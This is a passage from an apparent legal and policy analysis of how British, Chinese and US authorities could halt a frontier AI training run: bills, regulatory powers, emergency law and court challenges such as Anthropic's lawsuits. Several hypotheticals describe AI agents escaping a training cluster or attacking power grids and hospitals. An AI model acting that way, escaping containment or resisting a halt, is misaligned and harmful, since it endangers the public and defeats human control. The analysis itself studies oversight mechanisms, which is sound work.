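The clause might have one indirect effect on training. Smith says that if an energy company or data centre uses a model, the model's developer could come under the Bill as a critical supplier. The developer might then also receive a national-security direction under Part 4. If a grid operator depended on a model that was still being trained, a minister could perhaps forbid further changes to it until the developer had fixed a security flaw. This argument would not apply to a new model with no customers, because it would supply nothing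 critical.

### Sobel's bill to ban superintelligent AI

Sobel has also planned a much broader measure, the AI Security Bill, which would prohibit developing superintelligent AI in Britain and commit the country to seeking a worldwide ban. He said in The House's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that he would table it in September 2026. He argues that nobody will be able to control such a system if developers build it with anything like today's methods, so a power to shut it down afterwards may come too late.

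A ban on development would apply during training and would not depend on an incident, so it fits that danger better than NC12 does. The difficulty is deciding which runs to stop, because superintelligence is a property of a finished model, and even the developer may not know early in training how capable the model will be. To halt a run in time, officials would need a trigger they could measure earlier, such as the amount of computing power or the results of tests on checkpoints. Either trigger could stop harmless projects or miss dangerous ones.

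A backbencher's bill rarely becomes law unless the government gives it parliamentary time. Burnham told MPs on 30 November that humans must always keep control of AI systems, but he proposed to pursue this through an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Sobel concedes that his bill may not produce an international agreement by itself, but he expects it to make the government confront the risk.

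## Chinese state powers to suspend AI development

China has more binding rules on AI than Britain, but most of them cover services available to the public. To stop a training run, officials would have to rely on broader laws about research, data, networks and emergencies, or informally tell the company to stop. Chinese regulators often give such informal instructions, but they are not publicly known to have used either method to halt a frontier training run.

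*中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview of Chinese AI regulation by three lawyers, traces a series of ministerial rules from recommendation algorithms in 2022 to human-like AI in 2026. Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, a ministry's own rules can create only warnings, public criticism and limited fines. Harsher penalties need a basis in a statute or regulation of higher rank.

### The 2023 measures on generative AI

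The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures on generative AI with six other bodies in July 2023. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies, universities and other organizations that develop or use the technology but "have not provided generative AI services" to the mainland public, according to the unofficial translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The measures therefore do not cover a start-up training its first model.

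A company that already runs a chatbot has a weaker claim to the Article 2 exclusion. Article 7 requires providers to use lawfully sourced data in pre-training, and regulators can order a provider to correct a breach within a set time. If the company were training its next model on stolen data, it would presumably have to stop until it had replaced the data. The company could reply that Article 2 protects the new model until its release. Even if that argument failed, the order would depend on where the data came from, not on how dangerous the model was.

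The other powers apply when a service is released or afterwards, not during training. Under Article 14, a provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Under Article 17, a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment, and its provider must file details of the algorithm. The draft would have required every provider to apply for an assessment before serving the public, according to Library of Congress (2023).

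Article 21 lets the authorities order a provider "to suspend the provision of the related services" if the provider refuses to correct a breach or the case is serious. The article does not mention training. Article 19 may be more useful to inspectors, since it obliges providers to explain their training data and algorithms and to give technical help.

The rules on human-like AI, which took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover services such as companion chatbots, also concern what users can access. That month, the South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* that the two companies would switch off these agents. Their response shows how readily large Chinese companies withdraw a feature before a rule takes effect. But they could do this without changing the underlying models, so it is weak evidence of how they would respond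 to an order to stop training.

### Ethics review of research

Ethics review applies earlier, at the research stage. Ten government agencies adopted trial measures on AI ethics review on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)* (2026), and the measures took effect when issued in early April. They cover AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. An unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) contains no exception for unreleased models.

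The person in charge of a project applies to the organisation's own ethics committee, describing the data, the algorithms, the risks and a plan for emergencies. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. It must consider whether people can control the system and intervene in its operation. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation of an earlier draft, adds the political purpose of confirming that the technology does not undermine the social order led by the Communist Party.

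Article 17 requires the committee to keep reviewing the project after approval and allows it, where necessary, to decide on "suspending or terminating relevant activities". This wording plainly covers a training run. But the committee belongs to the developer, as does the risk framework under the EU's Code of Practice. A company without a capable committee must instead use an outside service centre. Local authorities and ministries can set up and supervise these centres, so officials might persuade one to suspend a project.

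Some projects need a second review by government-organised experts. China Electronics News lists three categories: systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; models and applications that can mobilise the public or guide its thinking; and highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with safety risks. A general-purpose chatbot could fall into the second category and an AI agent into the third. The experts have 30 days to respond, and the committee then considers their opinion and makes the final decision.

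Article 26 may exempt many frontier models from expert review, which it says may be unnecessary where another procedure, such as the filing for generative AI services, already includes ethical requirements. That filing is made before release, usually after the main training run has ended.

Follow-up reviews can be up to twelve months apart, or six for projects on the list, so a two-month training run could start and finish between them. The person in charge must promptly report any change in the risks, but relies on the developer's own tests to detect it. The measures also provide for a review within 72 hours in urgent circumstances, such as a public emergency, but set no deadline for suspending a project.

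Geopolitechs calls the system a "quasi-administrative approval process" and compares it to the regulation of medicines. The comparison fits the paperwork better than the power to stop a project, because a drug regulator can suspend a trial itself. Article 32 leaves penalties to other laws, including the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress. As revised in 2021, that law lets the competent department order corrections to research that endangers national security, harms the public interest or violates scientific ethics. The department can also terminate the project if it has public funding. To stop a privately funded run, officials would have to argue that dangerous research could be corrected only by stopping it.

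Chinese officials have stopped research on ethical grounds before. In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. The science ministry found out only after the twins were born, but within days of the announcement it said it had told the institutions concerned to suspend the scientific work of those involved. A Shenzhen court later found that He and his colleagues had forged ethics-review documents.

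The AI measures are also at an early stage. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that the industry ministry began with a pilot in provincial-level regions with national AI pilot zones.

### Laws on networks, data and national security

Four general statutes contain powers that might stop a run. They differ most in whether something has to go wrong first.

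| Provision | Who acts | Trigger | What the text allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 58 | Departments at provincial level or above | A network with relatively significant security risks, or a security incident | Summon the operator's head; the operator must "rectify" |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 60 | State Council, or others with its approval | A need to protect national security and public order, or to handle a major incident | "Restrict" network communications in a region |
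| Cybersecurity Law, Article 67 | Department in charge | An operator of critical infrastructure uses a product without a required security review | Order it to "cease use" |
| Data Security Law, Article 24 | The state; the article names no body | Data handling that affects or may affect national security | "Review", with a final decision |
| Data Security Law, Article 45 | Department in charge | Neglect of security duties, then refusal to correct it or serious consequences | "Suspend" operations; revoke licences |
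| National Security Law, Article 59 | The state; central bodies carry out the review | Activities that affect or may affect national security | "Review" |
| Emergency Response Law, Article 96 | Local government department | Neglect that leads to a relatively serious emergency | Order a "halt" to business; revoke permits |

Library of Congress' *China* (2026) reports that the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, affirms state support for AI and raises fines. The new Article 20 provides for support for research, training data and computing power, and for stronger risk monitoring, but gives no one the power to stop development.

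The law's older provisions are more useful. In CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), they define a network as any system of computers and related equipment that collects, stores, transmits, exchanges and processes information. That definition covers a training cluster, so the cluster's owner or manager is a network operator. If agents in a reinforcement-learning run escaped containment, Article 57 would require the authorities to make the operator take measures to stop the harm from spreading, and ending the run would be an obvious measure.

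If the operator refused, regulators could order it to rectify the failure, issue a warning and impose a fine of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) under Article 61 of the Cybersecurity Law, which covers failure to protect a network. They could not suspend its business under that article. Article 69 allows suspension or licence revocation for failing to remove prohibited content. The law therefore provides stronger sanctions for failing to remove prohibited chatbot output than for failing to stop AI agents from escaping a training cluster onto the internet.

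The authorities could use Article 67 to stop a run through its hardware. Operators of critical information infrastructure must submit equipment for review before buying it if it may affect national security. If they use chips without that review, the department can order them to stop using them and fine them up to ten times the purchase price. In May 2023, the regulator announced that products from the American memory maker Micron had failed such a review and told these operators to stop buying them. Article 67 would work only if the authorities had designated the data centre's operator as critical and the operator had broken the purchasing rule.

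The Data Security Law offers a more direct route. DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) translates "data" as any record of information in electronic or other form, and "data handling" as including its storage, use and processing. A checkpoint is such a record, and training a model consists largely of processing data. If a developer left its checkpoints vulnerable to theft and refused to fix the problem, the department in charge could order it to "suspend operations for rectification" under Article 45. "Suspend" fits a direct halt better than the other verbs in these statutes, and the suspension could last until the developer secured its checkpoints. A well-secured run would not trigger this power, however dangerous the model. Article 28 requires the development of new data technologies to benefit society and conform to ethics, but Article 45 sets no penalty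 for violating it.

A national-security review has a much lower threshold, because it requires only that an activity "may affect" national security. Officials could start one without waiting for an incident or a release. Clifford Chance's *China Finally Has Its State Council Level Legislation for Data Security* (2024) explains that newer State Council regulations also place a duty on companies that process data. Article 59 of the 2015 National Security Law is broader, covering technologies and projects as well as data.

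Neither statute specifies what a reviewing body may order, so a power to stop a run must be inferred from the power to review it. Past practice partly supports this inference. In July 2021, two days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York, the Cyberspace Administration opened a review and barred the company from registering new users. Two days later it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. The restrictions lasted about a year and a half, during which existing users could still book rides. The case shows that a review can begin with a partial suspension, but again the regulator was restricting a public service.

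### Emergency powers

The Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, covers natural disasters, accidents, public health events and public security incidents that "occur abruptly" and cause, or could cause, serious social harm, according to LexisNexis' *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2024)* (2024). An attack by AI agents on a hospital or power station would probably qualify. A training run that was going smoothly towards a dangerous model would be hard to describe as an abrupt event. British ministers would face the same difficulty under the Civil Contingencies Act.

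Once an emergency has begun, governments have the physical powers they would need to stop a training run. The 2007 version of the law let them take control of equipment, facilities and the power supply in a given area (China Daily, 2019). The revision keeps this authority for public security incidents. For accidents, it lets governments restrict the use of equipment and suspend business activities that might make the harm worse. Under Article 12, even a county government can requisition equipment and facilities if the response urgently requires it, but it must return them afterwards and pay fair compensation.

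The county government normally responds first to an emergency and passes it up if it cannot cope. The State Council takes charge of especially serious emergencies. Starting with the county may suit a fire or a flood, but a county government is unlikely to understand a training run and may depend on the data centre for tax revenue.

Article 96 allows the state to halt a business only as punishment for negligence that has already contributed to an emergency. The accompanying fine is at most 1 million yuan in the final text reproduced by Wei (2024). If ordinary measures fail, Article 103 lets the State Council or the national legislature's standing committee declare a state of emergency, and the legislature could then authorise extraordinary measures.

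Every measure must be proportionate, and officials must choose the one that does the least damage to the rights of those affected. Wei (2024) doubts that officials would follow these limits in a real emergency, given some of the drastic measures they took during Covid-19. The law's limits may therefore protect developers less than they appear to.

### Summonses, guidance and control of chips

Chinese regulators often get companies to comply without a formal order. They may summon executives to what Chinese law calls an interview or talks, tell them what is wrong and expect them to fix it. Article 58 of the Cybersecurity Law and Article 44 of the Data Security Law authorise such meetings, but officials may ask for much more than the statutes would let them order.

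Four financial regulators summoned Jack Ma and other executives of the payments company Ant Group on 2 November 2020. The next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's share offering, which would have been the largest in history. The exchange cited the meeting and regulatory changes. It acted without a court ruling, after investors had already placed their orders.

Oral guidance leaves even less of a record, and outsiders usually learn of it from anonymous sources. The Cyberspace Administration publicly summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over alleged security flaws in its H20 chip. In September the Financial Times reported that the same regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip. In November, Reuters reported guidance that state-funded data centres should use only Chinese AI chips, and that centres less than 30% complete should remove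 any foreign chips.

This guidance mostly affected computing power for future training runs. Companies could still use the Nvidia chips already in finished data centres. Officials are not known to have extended the guidance to chips in use. If they did, every run on those chips would have to stop or move to Chinese hardware, which can take months of engineering.

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips. DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia chips for training, while using Huawei's for inference. If the report is right, official guidance influenced how a leading laboratory trained a model and delayed the result, but the laboratory stopped following it when the chips proved inadequate for training.

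The state also owns much of what a training run depends on. The three big telecoms operators, all state-controlled, run large data centres, and state companies operate nearly all of the grid. An official can ask the manager of a state-owned data centre to disconnect a customer without finding a legal power over that customer, and the manager's career may depend on agreeing. Alibaba and ByteDance have large computing facilities of their own, but these still need electricity from the grid.

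### Suing over a suspension

A Chinese developer can challenge some halt orders in court. The Administrative Litigation Law allows suits over penalties such as suspending a business or revoking a licence, and a court can cancel an order that lacks evidence, breaks procedure or exceeds the agency's powers. Before imposing such a penalty, the agency must offer the company a hearing. The company has five working days to request one and must receive seven working days' notice of the hearing, so a formal suspension could take more than two weeks.

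The agency's order normally stays in force while the court hears the case. A judge can suspend the order if it would cause irreparable damage and if suspending it would not harm the national or public interest. A developer could argue that it falls further behind its competitors every week, but an agency that had called the model a threat to national security could easily reply that suspending the order would harm the national interest. The court ordinarily has six months to give judgment, which is longer than many training runs.

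Chinese courts will not hear challenges to some other halts. They do not accept cases about decisions that a statute makes final, and Article 24 of the Data Security Law makes national-security review decisions final. They also refuse cases about administrative guidance, because a company is in theory free to ignore it. A developer that stopped training after a telephone call from a regulator would therefore have nothing to challenge. When Didi's review ended in a fine of about 8 billion yuan, the company publicly accepted the decision and did not sue. No AI developer is known to have sued over an order to stop training.

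Legislatures provide another, slower check by reviewing general rules made by the governments below them. Wei describes a case from Puyang, a city in Henan province, whose government had let gas companies disconnect customers for certain violations. The city's legislature found that the policy unlawfully skipped written notice, a chance to fix the violation and an assessment of the danger, and the government amended it. A similar review could correct a city's standing policy on cutting power to data centres, but it would not quickly restore power to a particular training run.

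### Whether Beijing could stop any run at once

Suppose an AI company in Hangzhou runs a popular chatbot and is pre-training its successor in a data centre owned by a state telecoms operator. Five weeks before training ends, officials in Beijing conclude that the new model could help someone design a pathogen. The company has kept its checkpoints safe and broken no rule. Article 45 does not apply, there is no emergency yet, and a national-security review would have to rely on the inferred power to stop the run. But the officials could summon the chief executive and telephone the data centre's manager on Monday, and the run would very probably stop by Tuesday.

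China's campaign against cryptocurrency mining, which also relies on large numbers of chips and cheap power, lends some support to the view that Beijing can stop any training run, whatever the statutes provide. In June 2021 the Sichuan authorities gave power companies two days to disconnect 26 suspected mines. By July, China's share of Bitcoin mining was almost nothing, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance.

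By September of the same year, however, the Cambridge figures showed China back above a fifth of the world total, apparently because miners were operating in secret. Local governments had welcomed the miners for years before the crackdown, and some now compete for AI companies in the same way. A frontier run is harder to hide than a Bitcoin mine because it needs many thousands of advanced chips working together. But officials who can see a data centre's electricity use may not know which job is running on its chips. No published Chinese rule appears to require developers to report runs above a given size.

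Responsibility is also divided among several agencies. Under the ethics measures, the science ministry coordinates while the industry ministry and others supervise, according to SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration controls the release of public services, and the state planning agency has considerable influence over data centres. One agency might notice a dangerous run while another wanted it to continue. The Chinese government also wants Chinese models to keep up with American ones, even while it discusses AI risks with the US government.

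Some Chinese companies train models abroad, in data centres that do not draw power from the Chinese grid. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres, where they could use Nvidia chips. The Chinese government could still order the companies' managers in China to stop the training, but it could not send anyone to disconnect the machines.

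These limits make the claim about "any run" too strong. Once the leadership has identified a run at a large company and agreed to end it, the limits matter little, because a company with its executives, staff and customers in China has almost no way to refuse. They matter much more when the central government is not monitoring a small laboratory, or when only the developer's own engineers have noticed that a run is dangerous.

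## Court challenges to a halt order

Within hours of receiving a halt order, a developer in the United States can ask a federal judge to suspend it. The courts may need months or years to decide whether the order was lawful, so for a run with only weeks left, the temporary ruling matters most. No court is known to have ruled on an order to stop AI training. The closest cases are two lawsuits over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, in which one court suspended the government's action and another refused to.

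### The first two days

If the Commerce Department emailed a halt order to a developer at 5 pm on a Friday, a federal judge could rule on a request to block it by Sunday evening. The engineers would save a checkpoint and stop the run. Overnight, the company's lawyers would write a complaint, a request for a temporary restraining order and sworn statements about the cost of delay. Federal courts accept electronic filings at any hour and usually have a judge on call for emergencies, who could hear both sides by video on Saturday.

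Anyone who sues must have standing, meaning an injury that the order caused and a court can remedy. The developer plainly has standing, and a data-centre operator that loses rent probably does too. Customers have a weaker claim to standing, because they rarely have a right to use a model that is still in training. Outsiders may not know about a confidential order such as an "is-informed" letter.

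A company that agrees to a government request has no order to challenge in court, although it may be able to sue if officials used threats to suppress its speech. Perez writes, for example, that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 under protest at the government's request.

A restraining order that a judge issues without hearing the government lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. Judges often apply similar limits to orders they issue after hearing both sides. The government has an advantage at this stage because it can give the judge a classified statement that the developer's lawyers cannot read. If that statement warns that the model may attack the power grid, a judge with only a few hours to decide would probably leave the halt in place for a few days.

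### The preliminary injunction

A preliminary injunction can last until the final judgment. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the developer must show that:

- it is likely to win the case;
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction;
- the balance of hardships favours it;
- the injunction would be in the public interest.

Lost money does not usually count as irreparable harm, because the losing party can pay damages later. But the federal government is immune from most claims for damages. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an order of 8 April 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic's financial losses were irreparable if the company could not recover them. A developer whose cluster sat idle under a halt order could make the same argument.

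The last two questions, which judges combine when the government is the defendant, would be harder. In *Winter* the Supreme Court removed limits on the Navy's use of sonar because the need for realistic training outweighed the possible harm to whales. The Court relied heavily on the judgment of senior officers. Officials who swore that a training run endangered the country would expect similar deference, though a judge would have more reason to question them if they offered no evidence.

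### Appeals and emergency applications

If the developer wins an injunction, the government can appeal at once and ask for a stay, which would suspend the injunction and put the halt back into force. The appeals court considers much the same four factors, but the government has to make a strong showing that it will win. The court can also grant an administrative stay, which restores the halt for a few days while the judges read the filings.

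Delay weakens such a request. In a dispute over federal health funding, a judge of the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, wrote that the government's "inexplicable delay" ruled out showing irreparable harm, as it was required to do. A government that waited three weeks to appeal would have trouble arguing that each further day of training was dangerous.

Either side can then make an emergency application to the Supreme Court. It goes to the justice assigned to that circuit, who usually refers it to all nine. They consider whether the Court would probably take the case and reverse the lower court, and what harm would occur in the meantime. They may rule within days and need not give reasons. Classified evidence may matter less here. In January 2025 the Court upheld the law forcing TikTok's sale without relying on the classified evidence, but it gave substantial weight to the government's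 views on national security.

### Anthropic's two lawsuits

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and the company challenged both designations on 9 March 2026. It brought one case in a federal trial court in California and the other directly in the D.C. Circuit.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted a preliminary injunction 17 days later. The government appealed but did not seek an emergency stay. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She wrote in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum, and that the government had abandoned the claim that Anthropic could interfere with models already running on military systems. Lin also refused to delay her new injunction by seven days, because the government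 had obeyed the earlier one for five months without identifying any harm.

On 8 April, 28 days after Anthropic asked, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having a court manage how the military obtained AI during a war, and did not decide who was likely to win. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

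Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had applied a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to ordinary contractors (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the request appears to be still pending. The California injunction was in force in October (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) observes that the government only had to win once to leave Anthropic's business partners exposed. A government that based a halt order on two statutes would have the same advantage.

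A halt order differs from both designations. Suspending it would not make the government buy anything, so the D.C. Circuit's main concern would not apply. But a suspension would let the run continue, and no court could undo an attack by the run's agents. The outcome would probably depend on how specific the evidence of danger was. A judge could compromise by letting pre-training continue while forbidding the developer to give the model tools or release it.

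### A 100-day run halted on day 60

In an illustrative case, a 100-day training run costs $500 million, or $5 million a day. The government halts it at the end of day 60, when the developer has spent $300 million. The checkpoint is preserved, but the idle chips still cost $5 million a day. The developer sues on day 61.

| What happens | Idle days | Training ends | Cost of idle chips |
|---|---|---|---|
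| The order lapses after 14 days | 14 | Day 114 | $70 million |
| A judge suspends it 17 days after the suit, as in California | 18 | Day 118 | $90 million |
| It lasts until a ruling 200 days after the suit, as in the D.C. Circuit | 201 | Day 301 | About $1 billion |

The 14-day order costs the developer 14% of its original budget and sets it back two weeks against its competitors. The order would cost less if the developer could use the chips for other work. An order to delete the checkpoint would destroy $300 million worth of computation.

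If the judge suspends the halt on day 78, the run finishes on day 118. An appeals court that ruled 200 days after the suit would do so on day 261, more than four months after the run ended. The government would therefore need a stay of the judge's order. If it applied on day 79 and waited 28 days for an answer, as long as Anthropic waited, only 12 days of training would remain. An administrative stay on day 79 would restore the halt while the court considered the application.

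A halt still in force on day 261 would amount to cancellation. Keeping the chips idle that long would cost twice as much as the whole run, so the developer would almost certainly have put them to other use by then.

### An order without statutory authority

The developer would usually argue first that no law authorised the order. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He relied on his constitutional powers, not on a statute. The companies' lawyers were at a judge's home within half an hour of the broadcast in which Truman announced the seizure.

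Another judge refused a restraining order on 9 April. A third granted an injunction on 29 April, but the appeals court stayed it the next day. The Supreme Court took the case on 3 May and ruled six to three for the companies on 2 June. The ruling came only 55 days after the seizure, but the government had controlled the mills for nearly all of that time.

*Youngstown* would be a strong precedent against a president who halted a training run simply because he thought it dangerous. The government could point out that in 1947 Congress considered and rejected a power to seize factories, but it has never voted on halting AI training. Justice Clark, who voted against Truman, thought a president could act in a grave emergency if Congress had prescribed no procedure for it. That reasoning might support a brief halt while agents were attacking the grid, but it would hardly support an indefinite halt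 based on a forecast.

A halt order is harder to challenge under *Youngstown* when the government cites a statute as its authority. Judge Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had no authority to tell every federal agency to stop using its products. She relied on a 1994 Supreme Court ruling that a president does not violate the Constitution merely by exceeding the authority a statute grants. A developer facing an order under the Defense Production Act would therefore do better to argue that the Act does not authorize the order, and to invoke the major questions doctrine as well if the order was very broad.

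### Export controls and Legion's lawsuit

Developers normally challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court cancel a decision that is arbitrary, unsupported by evidence or contrary to law. 50 U.S.C. § 4821 removes that route for export controls. It exempts functions under the main part of the Export Control Reform Act from the procedure act's rules on judicial review and its usual requirements for public notice and comment.

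In Anthropic's California case, Judge Lin found the Pentagon's explanation contrived and its procedure defective under the Administrative Procedure Act. A developer could not challenge an "is-informed" letter on those grounds. It could still argue that the letter violated the Constitution, because courts do not read a statute as barring constitutional claims unless Congress says so clearly.

The developer could also argue that Commerce acted entirely outside its powers. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared this kind of claim to a "Hail Mary pass" because it rarely succeeds. The developer would normally have to show that the agency violated a specific statutory prohibition, not just that it misread the law.

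Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued over the June letter, faced this obstacle. It filed *Legion Legaltech v. United States* in Washington on 23 June 2026, asked the court to cancel the directive and indicated that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that Commerce had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act.

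Commerce's letter directly affected Legion's staff because the company employed Canadian developers in Canada. Legion could have pointed to them if Commerce had argued that the letter restricted foreigners and that Anthropic had chosen to withdraw the models from everyone. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" because a company could not regain ground lost in such a fast-moving market.

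Legion also argued that the models were protected informational materials, as the Harvard Law Review notes. This argument suits the narrow form of review better than a dispute over the meaning of "export", because § 4817 expressly forbids controls on such materials. The court never had to decide the question, because Legion voluntarily dropped its claims after Commerce withdrew the directive, as Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*.

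A short halt could end before a court reviews it. Courts sometimes decide a case after an order has ended if the dispute is likely to recur between the same parties and each order is too brief to litigate. But such a ruling could only help the developer with later training runs.

Even under § 4821, a letter forbidding American engineers to train an American company's model inside the United States would be much easier to challenge than the letter Legion contested, because such training involves no export.

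### Due process and secret evidence

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from depriving a person or company of liberty or property without due process. The government must generally give notice and a chance to respond before it acts, but it may act first in a real emergency. In 1981, for example, the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors immediately close surface mines that posed an imminent danger, because the owners could get prompt review afterwards.

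In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit applied these rules to Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. In Anthropic's case, Judge Lin cited that ruling. Unless officials show a specific need for urgency, they must tell the company what they plan to do, disclose their unclassified evidence and let the company reply in writing, but they do not have to disclose classified evidence. If nearly all the evidence against a training run were classified, the developer might have only a one-page summary to respond to.

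Lin's ruling shows why a chance to reply matters. The Pentagon warned in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation, but the company had no access to models once the Pentagon deployed them. A short exchange of letters could have corrected the mistake. A developer might similarly show that its agents had no connection to the network officials feared they would attack.

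The D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's due process claim in September because the Pentagon had promptly explained its decision and allowed the company to contest it. Even if a developer won such a claim, it might not be able to resume its run. In Hesai's case and two earlier ones, the court found a procedural violation but left the designation in place while the government corrected the violation.

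### Compensation for a stopped run

The government must also pay for private property it takes for public use. A developer would normally have to seek compensation in the Court of Federal Claims, and a suit there would not lift the halt.

A developer might not win compensation for a halt order. In 1942 the government ordered gold mines to close so that their workers and equipment could serve the war effort. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) that this was not a taking, because the government had neither occupied the mines nor used them. A halt order closely resembles that closure, since the developer keeps its chips and weights. The developer would have a better claim if the government used the chips or deleted a checkpoint, though the government can sometimes destroy dangerous property without paying.

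### Whether training is speech

A developer might challenge a halt order under the First Amendment. In 1995 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who had written an encryption program, challenged export rules that required a licence to publish it online. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him 2–1. It held that programmers use source code to express ideas, and that the licensing system gave officials too much power to block publication. But the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then loosened its rules, so *Bernstein* produced no binding appellate precedent.

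A developer could argue that its researchers write training code and select data to influence a model's expression, much as an editor influences a newspaper. But the halt would only stop chips from running the code, and people could still write and publish it. The resulting weights also convey nothing to anyone until someone uses the model. The *Bernstein* panel stressed that it was not treating all software as expressive.

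The D.C. Circuit's September ruling also treated training as a way of changing a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the court held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude's design and operation by training restrictions into it. The ruling helps the government only a little, because the judges were interpreting a procurement statute, not defining speech. Still, training seems closer to conduct than to speech, although some of the choices behind it are expressive.

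The strength of a developer's free-speech claim would depend partly on the reason for the halt. The Supreme Court held in 1986 that New York could close a bookshop that customers used for prostitution, because the closure had nothing to do with the books. A halt aimed at AI agents that had broken into a hospital's network would be similar. If officials stopped a run because the model might explain how to build a weapon, they would be objecting to information, and the developer's claim would be stronger.

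Even then, the government might win a temporary ban. In March 1979 it asked a court in Wisconsin to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge granted a restraining order on 9 March and a preliminary injunction on 26 March, reasoning that wrongly ruling against the government could contribute to nuclear war. The ban lasted until September, when a newspaper published similar information and the government dropped the case, *United States v. Progressive*.

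In United States v. Progressive (1979), a federal judge temporarily barred a magazine from publishing an article on hydrogen bomb design. Fear of a catastrophe clearly influenced him, and it might influence a judge considering an AI model. But the Atomic Energy Act expressly allowed the government to seek an injunction, and no comparable statute covers AI training. The case also ended before an appeals court ruled, so it is weak authority for a long ban.

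A developer that has criticised the government could also argue that a halt order punishes it for its opinions, which officials may not do even by restricting something that is not speech. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its opinions, citing Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's complaint about the company's "arrogance" and the timing of his actions. The D.C. Circuit's majority concluded instead that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. A developer would need similar evidence that officials stopped its run because of its opinions.

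### Asking a court to stop a run

If no statute let the government issue a halt order, it might itself sue to stop the run, relying on *In re Debs* (1895). During a railway strike in 1894, federal lawyers obtained an injunction against Eugene Debs and other leaders of the American Railway Union, and a court jailed Debs for disobeying it. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the injunction, holding that the government could ask courts to remove obstructions to interstate commerce and the mail. The Court compared blocking a railway to blocking a public road.

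Blocking a road is a classic public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares. If agents in a training run were disrupting the internet or the payments system, the government could reasonably compare that to blocking a road and ask for a restraining order the same day, without first proving that the developer had broken a particular statute.

Modern courts might not accept the argument. Letting a judge give the executive a power that Congress has not granted would partly undo *Youngstown*. In 1971, when the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, several justices stressed that Congress had not authorised such an injunction. Lower courts have since read *Debs* narrowly. In 1980, for example, a federal appeals court refused to let the government rely on it to sue Philadelphia over police brutality.

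Congress can also displace federal nuisance law by regulating the subject. The Supreme Court held in 2011 that the Clean Air Act prevented states from using federal nuisance law to limit power companies' carbon emissions. A developer could argue that computer-crime laws likewise displace federal nuisance claims over hacking by AI agents. But those laws do not regulate training, so this objection seems weaker than the one from *Youngstown*.

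The Justice Department used *Debs* in 2021 to challenge a Texas abortion law. A judge accepted the argument and granted an injunction, but the appeals court suspended it two days later, and the Supreme Court never decided whether the federal government could sue. The government can therefore still invoke *Debs*, but it is an unreliable basis for an emergency halt.

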